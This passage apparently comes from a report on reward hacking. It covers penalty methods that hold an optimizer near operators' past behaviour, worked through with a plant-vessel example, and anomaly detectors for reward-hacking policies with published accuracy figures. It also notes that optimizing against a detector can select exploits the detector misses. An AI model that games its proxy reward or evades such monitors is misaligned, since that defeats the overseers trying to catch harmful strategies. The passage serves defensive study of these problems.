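A second version by Liu and colleagues assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The worst-case weights show which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice, which could help an engineer revise the objective. But when the true reward depended on features that weren't included, this version lost much of its advantage, while the general version hardly changed.

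### A good strategy that the penalty rejects

Suppose running one vessel hotter in the four-stream plant cuts the treated waste by 3 tonnes an hour, of which 2 become product and 1 goes up the vent. The score rises by €1,150 an hour and the true value by €950, so the gain is real. Its break-even price is €1,150 a tonne, far above the €200 of harm each vented tonne does.

A limit that holds the vent at 4 tonnes an hour would rule it out, and the penalty might too. Suppose the score's standard deviation in the old records is €400 an hour and r is 0.8, which makes λ €240. The operators ran the vessel hot 1% of the time, in all sorts of conditions. An optimizer that ran it hot all the time would score about €1,140 an hour more than they did, but χ² would be 99 and the penalty about €2,390. The optimizer would therefore keep the old temperature.

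If the operators had run the vessel hot 5% of the time, χ² would be 19. The penalty would be about €1,050, less than the €1,090 gain, so the optimizer would make the change. The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues gives the same two answers. The physics and the harm are the same in both cases, and only the operators' habits differ.

The owner can make such a strategy acceptable by running the vessel hot in a supervised trial, measuring the vent and adding the results to the trusted records. This should happen only after someone has worked out where the gain comes from and calculated the break-even price. If the plant automatically added the optimizer's previous month of operation to those records, a series of small steps could make an exploit look normal.

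### Anomaly detection

Another option is to leave the optimizer unrestricted and raise an alarm when its behaviour looks unusual. Pan and colleagues built detectors that measure how much a new policy's choice of actions differs from a trusted policy's at each step. One detector averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Another takes the range of a similar measure, the Hellinger distance. The table shows the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

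| Flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen-Shannon | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed counted only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost omitted | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Neither detector was reliable across all five tasks, and an owner who doesn't know the flaw can't tell which one to use. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and Pan and colleagues left out those that were hard to classify, which probably made the detectors look better.

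More recent figures are higher. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games and simulations. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. A stricter threshold would raise the share of correct alarms to about 85–90% but catch only 65–70% of the hacking.

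Those figures would not hold in a plant where exploits are rare. Hacking occurred in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, which implies that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. If only 2% of an optimizer's strategies were exploits, nearly four in five alarms from the same detectors would be false.

A more basic obstacle is that the detector that contributed most compares the proxy reward with the true objective, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs a well-defined true objective. Operators who could calculate the true objective every hour would put it in the score. A detector that only compares current behaviour with past behaviour doesn't need a true objective, but it would flag the hotter vessel as readily as the exploit.

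Optimization can also defeat an alarm. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors during training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the detectors would then have to withstand a policy optimizing against them. If engineers keep the alarm out of the score, the optimizer gains nothing directly by avoiding it. But if they keep adjusting the optimizer until the alarms stop, they may end up selecting an exploit that the detector misses.
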